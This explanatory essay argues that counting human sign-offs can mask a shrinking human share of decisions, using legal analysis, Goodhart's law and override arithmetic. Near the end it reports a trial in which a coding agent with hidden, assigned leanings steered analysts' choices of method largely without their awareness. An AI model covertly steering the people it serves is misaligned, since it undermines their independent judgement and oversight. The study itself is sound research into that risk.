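# Why counting human sign-offs can hide a shrinking human share of decisions

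## What a sign-off records and why organisations count them

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks a computer system's output before anyone acts on it. Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use it where a wrong decision could do serious harm, and laws in many countries now require it in some form. To show that the check took place, organisations often record that a named person approved each output, and they use the total number of approvals as evidence that people remain in control. But an approval takes one click however much thought went into it, so the total may be a poor guide to how much people still decide.

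In an invented but ordinary case, a man claims housing support. The benefits office's software compares his declared income with payroll data, finds a gap and recommends refusal. An officer opens the case, sees the recommendation and clicks "approve", and a refusal letter goes out. The log records the claim number, the officer's name, the time and the word "approved". An auditor can tell from it that someone with the right login acted before the letter went out, but not whether the officer read the man's file or only the summary screen, or whether she would have paid the claim without the recommendation. The auditor also can't tell whether she could have rejected the recommendation in practice, because the office may require a written reason and a supervisor's agreement for anything other than approval.

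### Definitions

Suppose the office's software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, and officers accept 950 of them and change or reject 50. Each acceptance is a **sign-off**, a recorded human approval of an automated output, however little thought the officer gave it. The **approval rate** is the share of automated outputs that reviewers accept for any reason, here 95%. The **override rate** is the share they change or reject, here 5%. Since the two rates always add up to 100%, publishing both gives the public no more information than publishing one.

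The **deference rate** is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the machine's output, among those the reviewer would have decided differently alone. Suppose that officers working only from the files would have decided 150 of the 1,000 claims differently from the software, and that they overrode it in 50 of those and accepted its output in the other 100. The deference rate is then 100 out of 150, or about 67%. The log does not contain the figure of 150. To estimate it, the office would have to collect officers' own decisions on at least a sample of claims before they saw any recommendation. Even then, the deference rate would not show who was right, because in some of those 100 claims the software may have caught something that the officer would have missed.

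Other choices settled the man's claim before any officer opened it. Somebody chose the income gap at which the software recommends refusal, the payroll feed it reads, the button preselected on the screen, and the rule that sends some claims to an officer and pays others automatically. Each of these is an **upstream decision**, a choice about thresholds, defaults, data or routing made before any case reaches a reviewer. If the office halves the income gap that triggers a refusal, more people will get refusal letters, and every letter can still have an officer's approval.

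The **human share of decisions** is the fraction of choices that settle outcomes, in single cases or in the system's design, that depend on a person's own judgement. An officer who reads the file and would have stopped a bad refusal adds to this share, but a colleague who signs off without reading does not, even though both leave identical entries in the log. An official who sets the income threshold after weighing the consequences also adds to it, whereas a threshold that the software derives from past refusals and nobody examines does not. The share is less precisely defined than the other quantities, because measuring it requires deciding how much weight to give a threshold that affects thousands of claims relative to a judgement about one.

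### Why the law makes a human step valuable

Organisations record approvals largely because of the word "solely" in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, and when the person has given explicit consent. The benefits office needs one of these exceptions if the software refuses the housing claim by itself, but not if an officer takes the decision, because the decision is then not based solely on automated processing.

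Human review therefore serves two purposes, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths. It helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. An approval log is easy to produce as evidence for both. However, Green (2022) pointed out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that any nominal human involvement is enough under the letter of such laws, which gives organisations an incentive to have someone rubber-stamp decisions to escape the rules.

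The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since narrowed that loophole. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. Because the lender makes the final choice, it was arguable that the score was only an input. But the national court said lenders relied on the scores so heavily that a poor one almost always led to refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself automated decision-making where the third party "draws strongly" on it, in the wording the law firm Michalsons gives. The ruling dealt with a score passed from one organisation to another, so applying its reasoning to a benefits officer who follows her own office's software would be a further step, though not a large one.

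Article 22 is still in force in the EU as originally adopted. The European Commission proposed a wider reform of the GDPR in November 2025. An early compromise text among the member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

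In Britain, by contrast, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister may make regulations specifying kinds of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

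The consequences of failing the test have also changed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. For most solely automated decisions, an organisation must now tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data are still more tightly restricted. A disability benefit claim will normally rest on health data, so an officer's involvement can still determine whether the office needs a special legal ground to act.

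The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves a hundred recommendations without reading them has still had that opportunity each time, so a log of sign-offs is close to full proof of compliance. Under the wording that applies to the benefits office, the log proves only that a human was involved, and whether that involvement was meaningful is open to dispute. The ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

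The EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, differs in requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. The article also names **automation bias**, the tendency to accept an automated output over other evidence or one's own judgement, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

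None of these duties has begun to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

The rules don't apply to systems already in service before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public bodies must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. The invented benefits office could wait until then if its software were already in service and its design didn't change significantly.

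Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do, and an approval log is weak evidence of that. When the officer clicked to approve, she may have understood a working override button and chosen not to use it, or she may never have noticed it. The article comes close to requiring a count only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Elsewhere, organisations have little to measure oversight against. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains a challenge to define when oversight is truly effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act concentrates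 on providers and so deals inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, context would include the number of claims an officer must clear in a day. Without an agreed standard for effective review, an organisation can at least produce a tally of approvals on request.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

These laws belong to a wider pattern, and Green's article is the fullest attempt to describe it. He collected 41 policy documents that mandate human oversight of algorithms in the public sector or give guidance on it. By "oversight" he meant human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which is the same moment that a sign-off records. He then sorted the documents by the principle that each one stressed:

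| Principle | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, reading the academic literature and following up controversial tools, so the sample is not exhaustive. Ten of the 14 documents in the middle row concern American risk assessments for criminal justice or child welfare, and several of those ten come from the vendors or agencies behind the tools. The survey is better evidence of how institutions defend their algorithms than of how common each approach is worldwide.

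Green first finds that people cannot perform the oversight that the policies require. He reviewed studies in which people deferred to automated advice that was wrong, overrode advice that was right, and still showed automation bias after training. One reason he gives is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. He judges the "meaningful" policies little better. None of them defines the word. They generally call for reviewers to be free to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the evidence, but he found little sign that these conditions improve results or that agencies can achieve them.

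Green put this somewhat more strongly than the evidence allows. He cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he says that how well human oversight can work at best is an open empirical question. He also considers some measures promising, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. The safer conclusion is that governments wrote oversight into law without evidence that it works, and that whoever relies on it should now have to show that it does.

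The second finding is that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Once a human is involved, an agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and, when critics object, call it a mere aid to human judgement. Responsibility also shifts down to the front-line operator. Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change sentences, and needs a better safeguard than a judge's presence if it is. The objection seems logically sound, but as a claim about how governments behave, the second finding rests on a handful of cases. The survey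 cannot show how many agencies would have dropped a poor system if they had no human reviewer to point to.

Green also warns against relying on override counts to solve the problem. Some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives organisations a reason to record some disagreement. But people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. A benefits office could raise its override rate from 5% to 10% by reversing sound recommendations, and its oversight would look better on paper. Green would instead move scrutiny to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win approval after public review.

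In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also divide oversight into at least three layers. In the benefits office, the officer who can stop a single refusal provides real-time oversight. Someone who watches the pattern of refusals across thousands of claims and can have the software redesigned would provide systemic oversight, and someone who can enforce the legal rules would provide compliance oversight. A log of sign-offs covers only the first layer.

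Their standard is right in principle, but it is much harder to apply than a count. The office would need to know which of its refusals were wrong, and when a wrongly refused claimant does not appeal, the file contains no record of the error.

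## The theoretical argument: how the count can stay level while human influence falls

An office that can't easily find its own wrong decisions tends to manage by what it can count, and approvals are easy to count. This creates two problems. Staff may adapt to the count until it no longer reflects careful review, which is an old problem in economics and social science. And even if nobody adapts, the totals of sign-offs and overrides aren't enough to calculate how often reviewers defer.

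### Goodhart's law

**Goodhart's law** is that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it is used to manage people. It began as a joke about monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that within a couple of years it had broken down for broad money, the measure officials preferred, while the equivalent relationship for narrow money still worked. He saw something similar in most developed countries, where the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator almost always failed worst.

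Goodhart attributed much of the British failure to the policy change itself. Once the limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and some borrowers could apparently profit by depositing the money they borrowed. He generalized the pattern in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. He originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

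The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studies of public administration. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979; republished as Campbell, 2011) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Where officials judged police forces by the share of crimes solved, some forces didn't record complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. When an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, their interviews became quick and ineffective. Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal, but the employment office is very similar to a benefits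 office that counts approvals.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on audits of British universities. In that version, which FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes, a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted text that appears to be by Goodhart, notes that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. A benefits office that must prove it has human oversight is in that position, because it both counts the sign-offs and relies on the result.

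### Which variants apply to sign-offs

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship to the goal. Here the goal is that a person judges each case, and the proxy is the number of approvals. All four kinds can affect sign-offs, though not equally.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In the bluntest form, metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric directly and leaves the goal untouched. A benefits office does this when it programs its software to hold back every letter until someone clicks "approve". Every letter then has a sign-off, no matter how many of the files officers read.

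The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with different aims. If the office ranks officers by files cleared, an officer can raise her total by reading less. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to an incentive cobra effects, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An officer who reads less may sincerely believe that a quick look is enough, and the ranking rewards that belief.

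The *extremal* variant occurs when the metric moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. An officer who signs 20 files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, so her sign-off is fair evidence that she read the file. At 200 files a day she has under two and a half minutes for each, and a manager who assumes that ten times as many approvals means ten times as much review will greatly overestimate the review taking place.

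In the *regressional* variant, selecting for high scores also selects for noise. Suppose the office picks the officers with the most sign-offs to train new staff. Their totals reflect both diligence and luck in drawing easy files, so on average they'll be less diligent than their totals suggest. This variant matters least for the argument, because a manager can't select on an office-wide total that always equals the number of files. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original law was about regressional effects, and calls the adversarial category too broad to be of much use. Both criticisms seem fair, but they concern how the effects are named and don't affect whether the four mechanisms can operate.

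How much damage this does depends on what the extra approvals displace. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often very large gaps between metric and goal occur. Their proof doesn't cover officers and files, but the distinction is still useful. Empty approvals are useless on files nobody would have read, but the target makes review worse if officers find time for those approvals by skimming files they used to read properly.

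### What the override rate can reveal

Now suppose nobody games anything. The benefits office requires an officer to approve every letter it sends. An officer who overrides a recommendation has the software redraft the letter and then approves the new draft, so 1,000 files a month always produce 1,000 sign-offs.

Let independent disagreement be the share of files on which the officer, working alone, would have decided differently from the software. She accepts the software's output on some of those files, at the deference rate, and overrides it on the rest, so:

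**override rate = independent disagreement × (1 − deference rate)**

The formula does not require statistical independence, because the deference rate is defined as a share of the disagreements. It does assume that officers never override a recommendation they would have reached themselves. If they sometimes do so to make the log show some disagreement, the log will contain extra overrides that do not reflect their judgement. To account for these, the office would have to add a second term equal to the share of files on which officers agree with the recommendation multiplied by the rate at which they override it anyway.

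The table compares the office at the start with two possible later states.

| | Start | Later, with more deference | Later, with a better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-offs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Independent disagreement | 15% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Deference rate | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Files the officer alone would have decided differently | 150 | 100 | 25 |
| Overrides | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Disagreements that ended in acceptance | 30 | 80 | 5 |

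The sign-off count doesn't change. The override rate falls from 12% to 2% in both later states, but for different reasons. With more deference, officers have largely stopped acting on their own view. Disagreement falls by a factor of 1.5 and willingness to override by a factor of 4, which together give the sixfold fall. With the better machine, officers are exactly as willing to override as before, and the whole fall comes from a sixfold drop in disagreement.

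The override rate alone therefore cannot determine both how often officers disagree with outputs and how often they defer when they disagree. An override rate of 2% fits a deference rate of zero if officers disagree with 2% of outputs, 50% if they disagree with 4%, and 90% if they disagree with 20%. It establishes only that officers disagreed with at least as many outputs as they overrode.

A steady override rate can also hide a fall in human influence from managers. Suppose officers review 1,000 outputs, disagree with 5% of them, and defer to the software in 20% of those cases. They override 40 outputs and accept 10 that they disagree with. Then the office starts using the software on a kind of claim it handles badly. Officers now disagree with 20% of outputs, but they are busier and defer in 80% of those cases. Out of another 1,000 outputs, they still override 40 but accept 160 that they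 disagree with.

Leaving corrected files out of the count makes it more misleading. The office would start with 880 sign-offs and later have 980, so human control would appear to grow as officers overrule the software less. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for organisations to review individual cases as well as rejection and correction rates, because a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. A low rate doesn't show on its own whether oversight is good or bad either.

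### Files that never reach a reviewer

Suppose the office now lets the software close another 4,000 files a month without showing them to anyone. Officers still sign 1,000, but the share of all cases in which they change the outcome has fallen from 12% at the start (120 of 1,000) to 0.4% (20 of 5,000).

The formula needs one more factor to cover this, the share of all files that reach a reviewer:

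**share of outcomes that reviewers change = share of files reviewed × independent disagreement × (1 − deference rate)**

With the higher deference rate, this is 20% × 10% × 20%, or 0.4%. Fewer overrides account for a factor of 6 in the thirtyfold fall, and the change in routing for a factor of 5. A log of sign-offs doesn't show the effect of the routing change, because files that no officer opened have no entry in it.

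How much influence officers have lost depends on where the 4,000 files came from. If they are new claims that the office couldn't have handled before, officers have kept their say over their old work, though they settle a smaller part of what the office does. If officers used to decide all 4,000 by hand, they have lost much more than the fall from 12% to 0.4% suggests. The human share of decisions also includes any careful choice about which files the software may close, but neither the 0.4% nor the approval log includes that choice.

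Routing is only one of the choices made before a person decides. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for example when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. An officer may override a cost-based recommendation without ever asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. Even with a deference rate of zero, the system could have settled most of the question in advance.

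### Why deference tends to rise

The arithmetic shows that rising deference could go unnoticed. There are also ordinary reasons to expect deference to rise.

People come to trust software that has a good record, often with justification. Suppose a claim can only be paid or refused, an officer working alone is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the software is right 85% of the time, she will be right in about 61% of their disagreements, but if it improves to 95%, she will be right in only about 32%. An officer who knew these figures, and had no special reason for confidence in a particular case, would reasonably start to defer to the software. Whether her deference gives claimants better decisions is a separate question.

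In practice she won't know the figures, only that she has approved hundreds of recommendations and heard few complaints. But uncontested mistakes don't come to light, so the good record that leads her to trust the recommendations includes mistakes that she and her colleagues missed, and it looks better the less they check.

The other pressures affect what she does when she still thinks she is right. If the office wants a written reason for each override, overriding takes more effort than clicking to accept. She also risks more blame for a wrong override, because it has her name on it and departs from the official recommendation, whereas the blame for a wrong acceptance falls partly on the software and the managers who bought it.

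A simple model shows how these costs add up. Let *v* be the value she places on a right outcome, *c* the cost of writing up an override, *b* the blame she expects for a wrong override and *a* the blame she expects for a wrong acceptance. If *p* is the probability that she is right and the software wrong, overriding is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*b* − *c* to her, and accepting is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *pa*. She does better to override only if:

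***p* > (*v* + *b* + *c*) / (2*v* + *a* + *b*)**

With no paperwork and equal blame, the threshold is one half, so she follows whichever view is more likely to be right. Suppose instead that the right outcome is worth 10 points, and that she loses 2 points for the paperwork, 6 for a wrong override and 1 for a wrong acceptance. The threshold rises to 18/27, so she will accept outputs she thinks are probably wrong unless she is at least two-thirds sure they are wrong. If a heavier workload raises the loss from paperwork from 2 points to 8, because every minute spent on one file delays several others, she has to be about 89% sure. The numbers are invented, and the result would reverse in an office that punished wrong acceptances severely enough. That can happen after a disaster, when the person who signed may take the blame, but on an ordinary day the prospect is remote.

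*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly warns that review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. It adds that oversight depends on the institution's willingness to accept the burden of an override. Direct evidence is thin, however, because most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms used simulated conditions.

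The pressures can also reinforce each other. When deference rises, overrides become rarer, and a manager may take this as proof that the software has improved, mistaking the middle column of the table for the right-hand column. If she then gives each officer more files, stopping to object becomes harder and deference rises further.

### How comparison with last year hides slow change

This can happen gradually. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It also notes that if approvals become a formality, a system has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or policy states. The office's deference rate could rise from 20% to 80% without staff noticing a change in any single month.

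Suppose the override rate falls by a fifth each year, and the office investigates any fall of more than a quarter from the previous year. The rate goes from 12% to 9.6%, then 7.7%, then 6.1%, and reaches about 2% after eight years. The office never investigates because it uses a shifting baseline, comparing each year's rate with a level that earlier declines have already lowered. With a **fixed baseline**, a reference value measured at a set date and kept for all later comparisons, the same rule would trigger an investigation in the second year, when the rate was 36% below its starting point.

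An office could miss this drift even if it measured deference directly. If deference rose evenly from 20% to 80% over the same eight years, that would be 7.5 percentage points a year, and a rule that flagged annual increases of 10 points would not catch it. Staff turnover makes the drift harder to see from inside, since an officer who joins in year six learns from her colleagues how much checking is normal, and the colleagues who remember doing more have often left.

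Officers' own judgement can drift too. After years of reading the software's recommendations, an officer may come to weigh evidence as the software does, even on a file where she sees no recommendation. Independent disagreement would then fall even though the software had not improved. The drop from 15% to 10% in the middle column could come from better software or from officers adopting its way of weighing evidence. To tell which, the office would need a standard that didn't drift with its staff, such as files with a known correct answer or reviewers who had never used the system.

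### Was the count ever valid?

One objection is that Goodhart's law is the wrong diagnosis because sign-offs never tracked human judgement, so they can't have stopped tracking it. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) supports this view of the law, explaining that it concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of their time. For example, sales of wedding rings might predict births well in a society where most couples buy rings, marry and then have children. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

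Some approval counts become weaker evidence of human judgement when software takes over the work behind each signature. When an officer had to work out a benefit award by hand and write the decision letter, she could hardly sign without doing that work, so it was reasonable to treat her signature as evidence of judgement. Once software did the calculation and wrote the letter, she could sign without doing the work, though her signature looked the same in the file.

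Other counts never had that connection. An organisation that introduces an approval button along with a new system may never have had a period in which approvals reflected careful review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes approval steps that only record a click and can't change the action that follows. It uses the term "compliance theater" for a control that appears to fit the policy description but does nothing about the risk the policy names. Green's finding that people generally can't perform the oversight that policies require also supports the objection, at least for many public bodies. In those cases the objection is right, and the count has not decayed.

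The objection doesn't affect the formula for overrides, which doesn't rely on Goodhart's law, but it matters for what an organisation should do next. A better measure would fix the problem for good if the only fault was a badly chosen count, but it will degrade as well if people also adapt to whatever measure their managers use. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that applying a metric naively can distort a system in ways that undermine the original goal, and that some forms of the problem are unavoidable. So even an organisation whose count was worthless from the start has to plan for its next measure to be corrupted.

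### Agreement can also be a decision

A second, more serious objection is that an officer who reads a file, thinks it through and agrees with the software has made a decision just as much as one who overrides it. If so, the share of outcomes that reviewers change badly understates how much they decide, because conscientious officers using excellent software might override almost nothing.

This is correct, so 12% and 0.4% are only lower bounds on the share of outcomes that officers decide. The upper bound assumes that officers gave real thought to every file on which they agreed with the software, and leaves out only the disagreements in which they deferred. At the start, that gives 850 agreements and 120 overrides, or 97% of 1,000 outcomes. After deference rises and routing changes, it gives 900 agreements and 20 overrides, or 18.4% of 5,000. Almost all of the fall comes from routing, because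 the upper bound would have dropped only to 92% if the office had still sent every file to an officer.

The truth lies somewhere between the bounds, and its position depends on why officers defer. Suppose they do so only because they haven't read the file, always override when they have read it and disagree, and read files without regard to whether they will disagree. A deference rate of 20% then means that they read 80% of the files, and a deference rate of 80% means that they read 20%. The better machine now gives a different result from rising deference, even if the office sends the same 4,000 extra files straight through in both cases:

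| Share of all outcomes | Start | More deference, 4,000 files unreviewed | Better machine, 4,000 files unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by an officer (lower bound) | 12% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Settled after an officer read the file | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Changed by an officer, or the same as the officer would have chosen alone (upper bound) | 97% | 18.4% | 19.9% |

The middle row is closest to what people usually mean by human control, because it counts agreement only when the officer has thought about the case. But it rests on strong assumptions. Officers who are good at spotting suspicious cases could read far fewer files and still catch most of the decisions they would disagree with. Officers who read everything but lack the confidence to object would have a high deference rate despite having read the files.

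A reviewer's agreement is a decision only if it could have gone the other way had the recommendation been wrong. Ji makes a related point about people whose lives AI systems shape, who can accept a path a system has laid out and appear to have chosen it when they only drifted into it. An approval log can't show whether a reviewer chose or drifted, because it contains only what they did with the recommendation they saw. To learn what they would have done with a different one, the office has to ask for their decision before they see any recommendation, or plant a wrong one and see whether they catch it.

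## Experiments on how far people follow the machine

An experimenter can change the machine's output and see whether the person's decision changes with it, which a benefits office can't do with its log. Recent experiments have done this with data analysts, bank and personnel staff, software testers and physicians.

### Choices with no right answer

Research on reliance usually counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. This requires questions with known answers, but many professional choices have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) begins from the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

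Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They gave data to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a policy or treatment made. The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, and had to advise a fictional farming cooperative whether to extend a subsidised advice service to all its farms or close it. The board's threshold was a productivity rise of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

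Before they could estimate the rise, the analysts had to settle four questions of method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the trial's diagram of the options:

| Question | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Levels of productivity, with adjustments for other differences between farms |
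| Which farms to cover | Farms enrolled in the service | The cooperative's full membership |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

For each analyst and each question, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip set its lean on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned lean.

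Because a coin flip decides which option the agent recommends to each analyst, the experiment can measure the agent's influence without the right answer that other experiments use. If every analyst already preferred yield per hectare and the agent always recommended it, they would agree every time, but their agreement would not show whether the agent had influenced them. With a coin flip, the agent recommends yield per hectare to only about half of the analysts, so analysts who ignored it would match its recommendation about half the time. This holds for any mix of preferences, because the coin flip is unrelated to what an analyst already thinks. Agreement well above 50% therefore has to come from the agent's influence.

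On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This means they chose an option 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% of the time when the agent argued for the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The 72% is also an estimate of the deference rate, assuming that analysts always kept their own choice when the agent agreed with it. The coin put the agent on the side the analyst would have taken alone in about half of the decisions, and under that assumption these account for 50 of the 86 points. The other 36 points come from the half in which the agent argued for the option the analyst would have rejected, so analysts deferred in 36 out of 50 of those cases, or 72%. If some analysts dropped their own choice even when the agent agreed with it, the true rate would be higher.

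The agent mostly offered a position where analysts had not yet taken one, which is different from talking them out of firm opinions. On 77% of the decisions it stated its side first, and the authors suspect that many analysts had no view by then, KIberblick reports. On 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, so second thoughts alone can't explain the switching. Such cases must have been few, since the agent's view usually came first, but stating an opinion seems to have given analysts only limited protection against being swayed.

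The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points (p = 0.069). A gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect, so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard. The estimate that the lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own figures is also inconclusive (p = 0.110).

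But the earlier choices had already done much to settle the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the agent's four leans on method to predict whether analysts would recommend extending or closing the service. The leans alone predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. The threshold is only 3–4%, and each choice of method could move the estimated rise in productivity by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report.

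A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would therefore have stepped in too late. The same could happen in a benefits office if the software chose which months of payroll data to average and the officer decided only whether the resulting gap justified a refusal.

The analysts' own accounts showed little sign of the agent's influence. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting doesn't explain this. Nobody guessed that the agent's position was fixed in advance, and those who followed it every time were as confident as the rest.

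Some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing and so could reasonably call the recommendation their own. The trial can't distinguish them from analysts who simply went along. Either way, an office that asks its officers to write reasons for each approval, as proof of independent review, could end up collecting the software's reasons in the officers' words.

### Who took part, and how one-sided the agent was

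The 72-point effect is too large for the trial's weaknesses to explain, though they limit how far it applies. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance keeps researchers from later picking whichever analysis gives the best result. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect but more for the 17-point effect, where a small change of method could move the p-value across the 5% threshold.

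The trial also left out 11 of the 61 analysts recruited, who chose to work without the agent, 新智元 reports. The rest may have been more willing to trust an AI. If the agent had no influence on those 11, its average effect among all 61 was 59 points. This lower figure is the better estimate for a workplace where staff can decline to use the agent. Analyses done with the agent also contained fewer serious errors, so some of the deference may have been sensible.

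Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the effect, according to IT之家. But with only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and all worked with synthetic data in a subject new to them.

The agent was probably more one-sided than an ordinary assistant, since its instructions told it to argue for one option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. But ordinary agents have leanings too. KIberblick reports that without an assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used it, their analyses could agree mainly because they started from the same defaults.

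### Advice that favours the worse option

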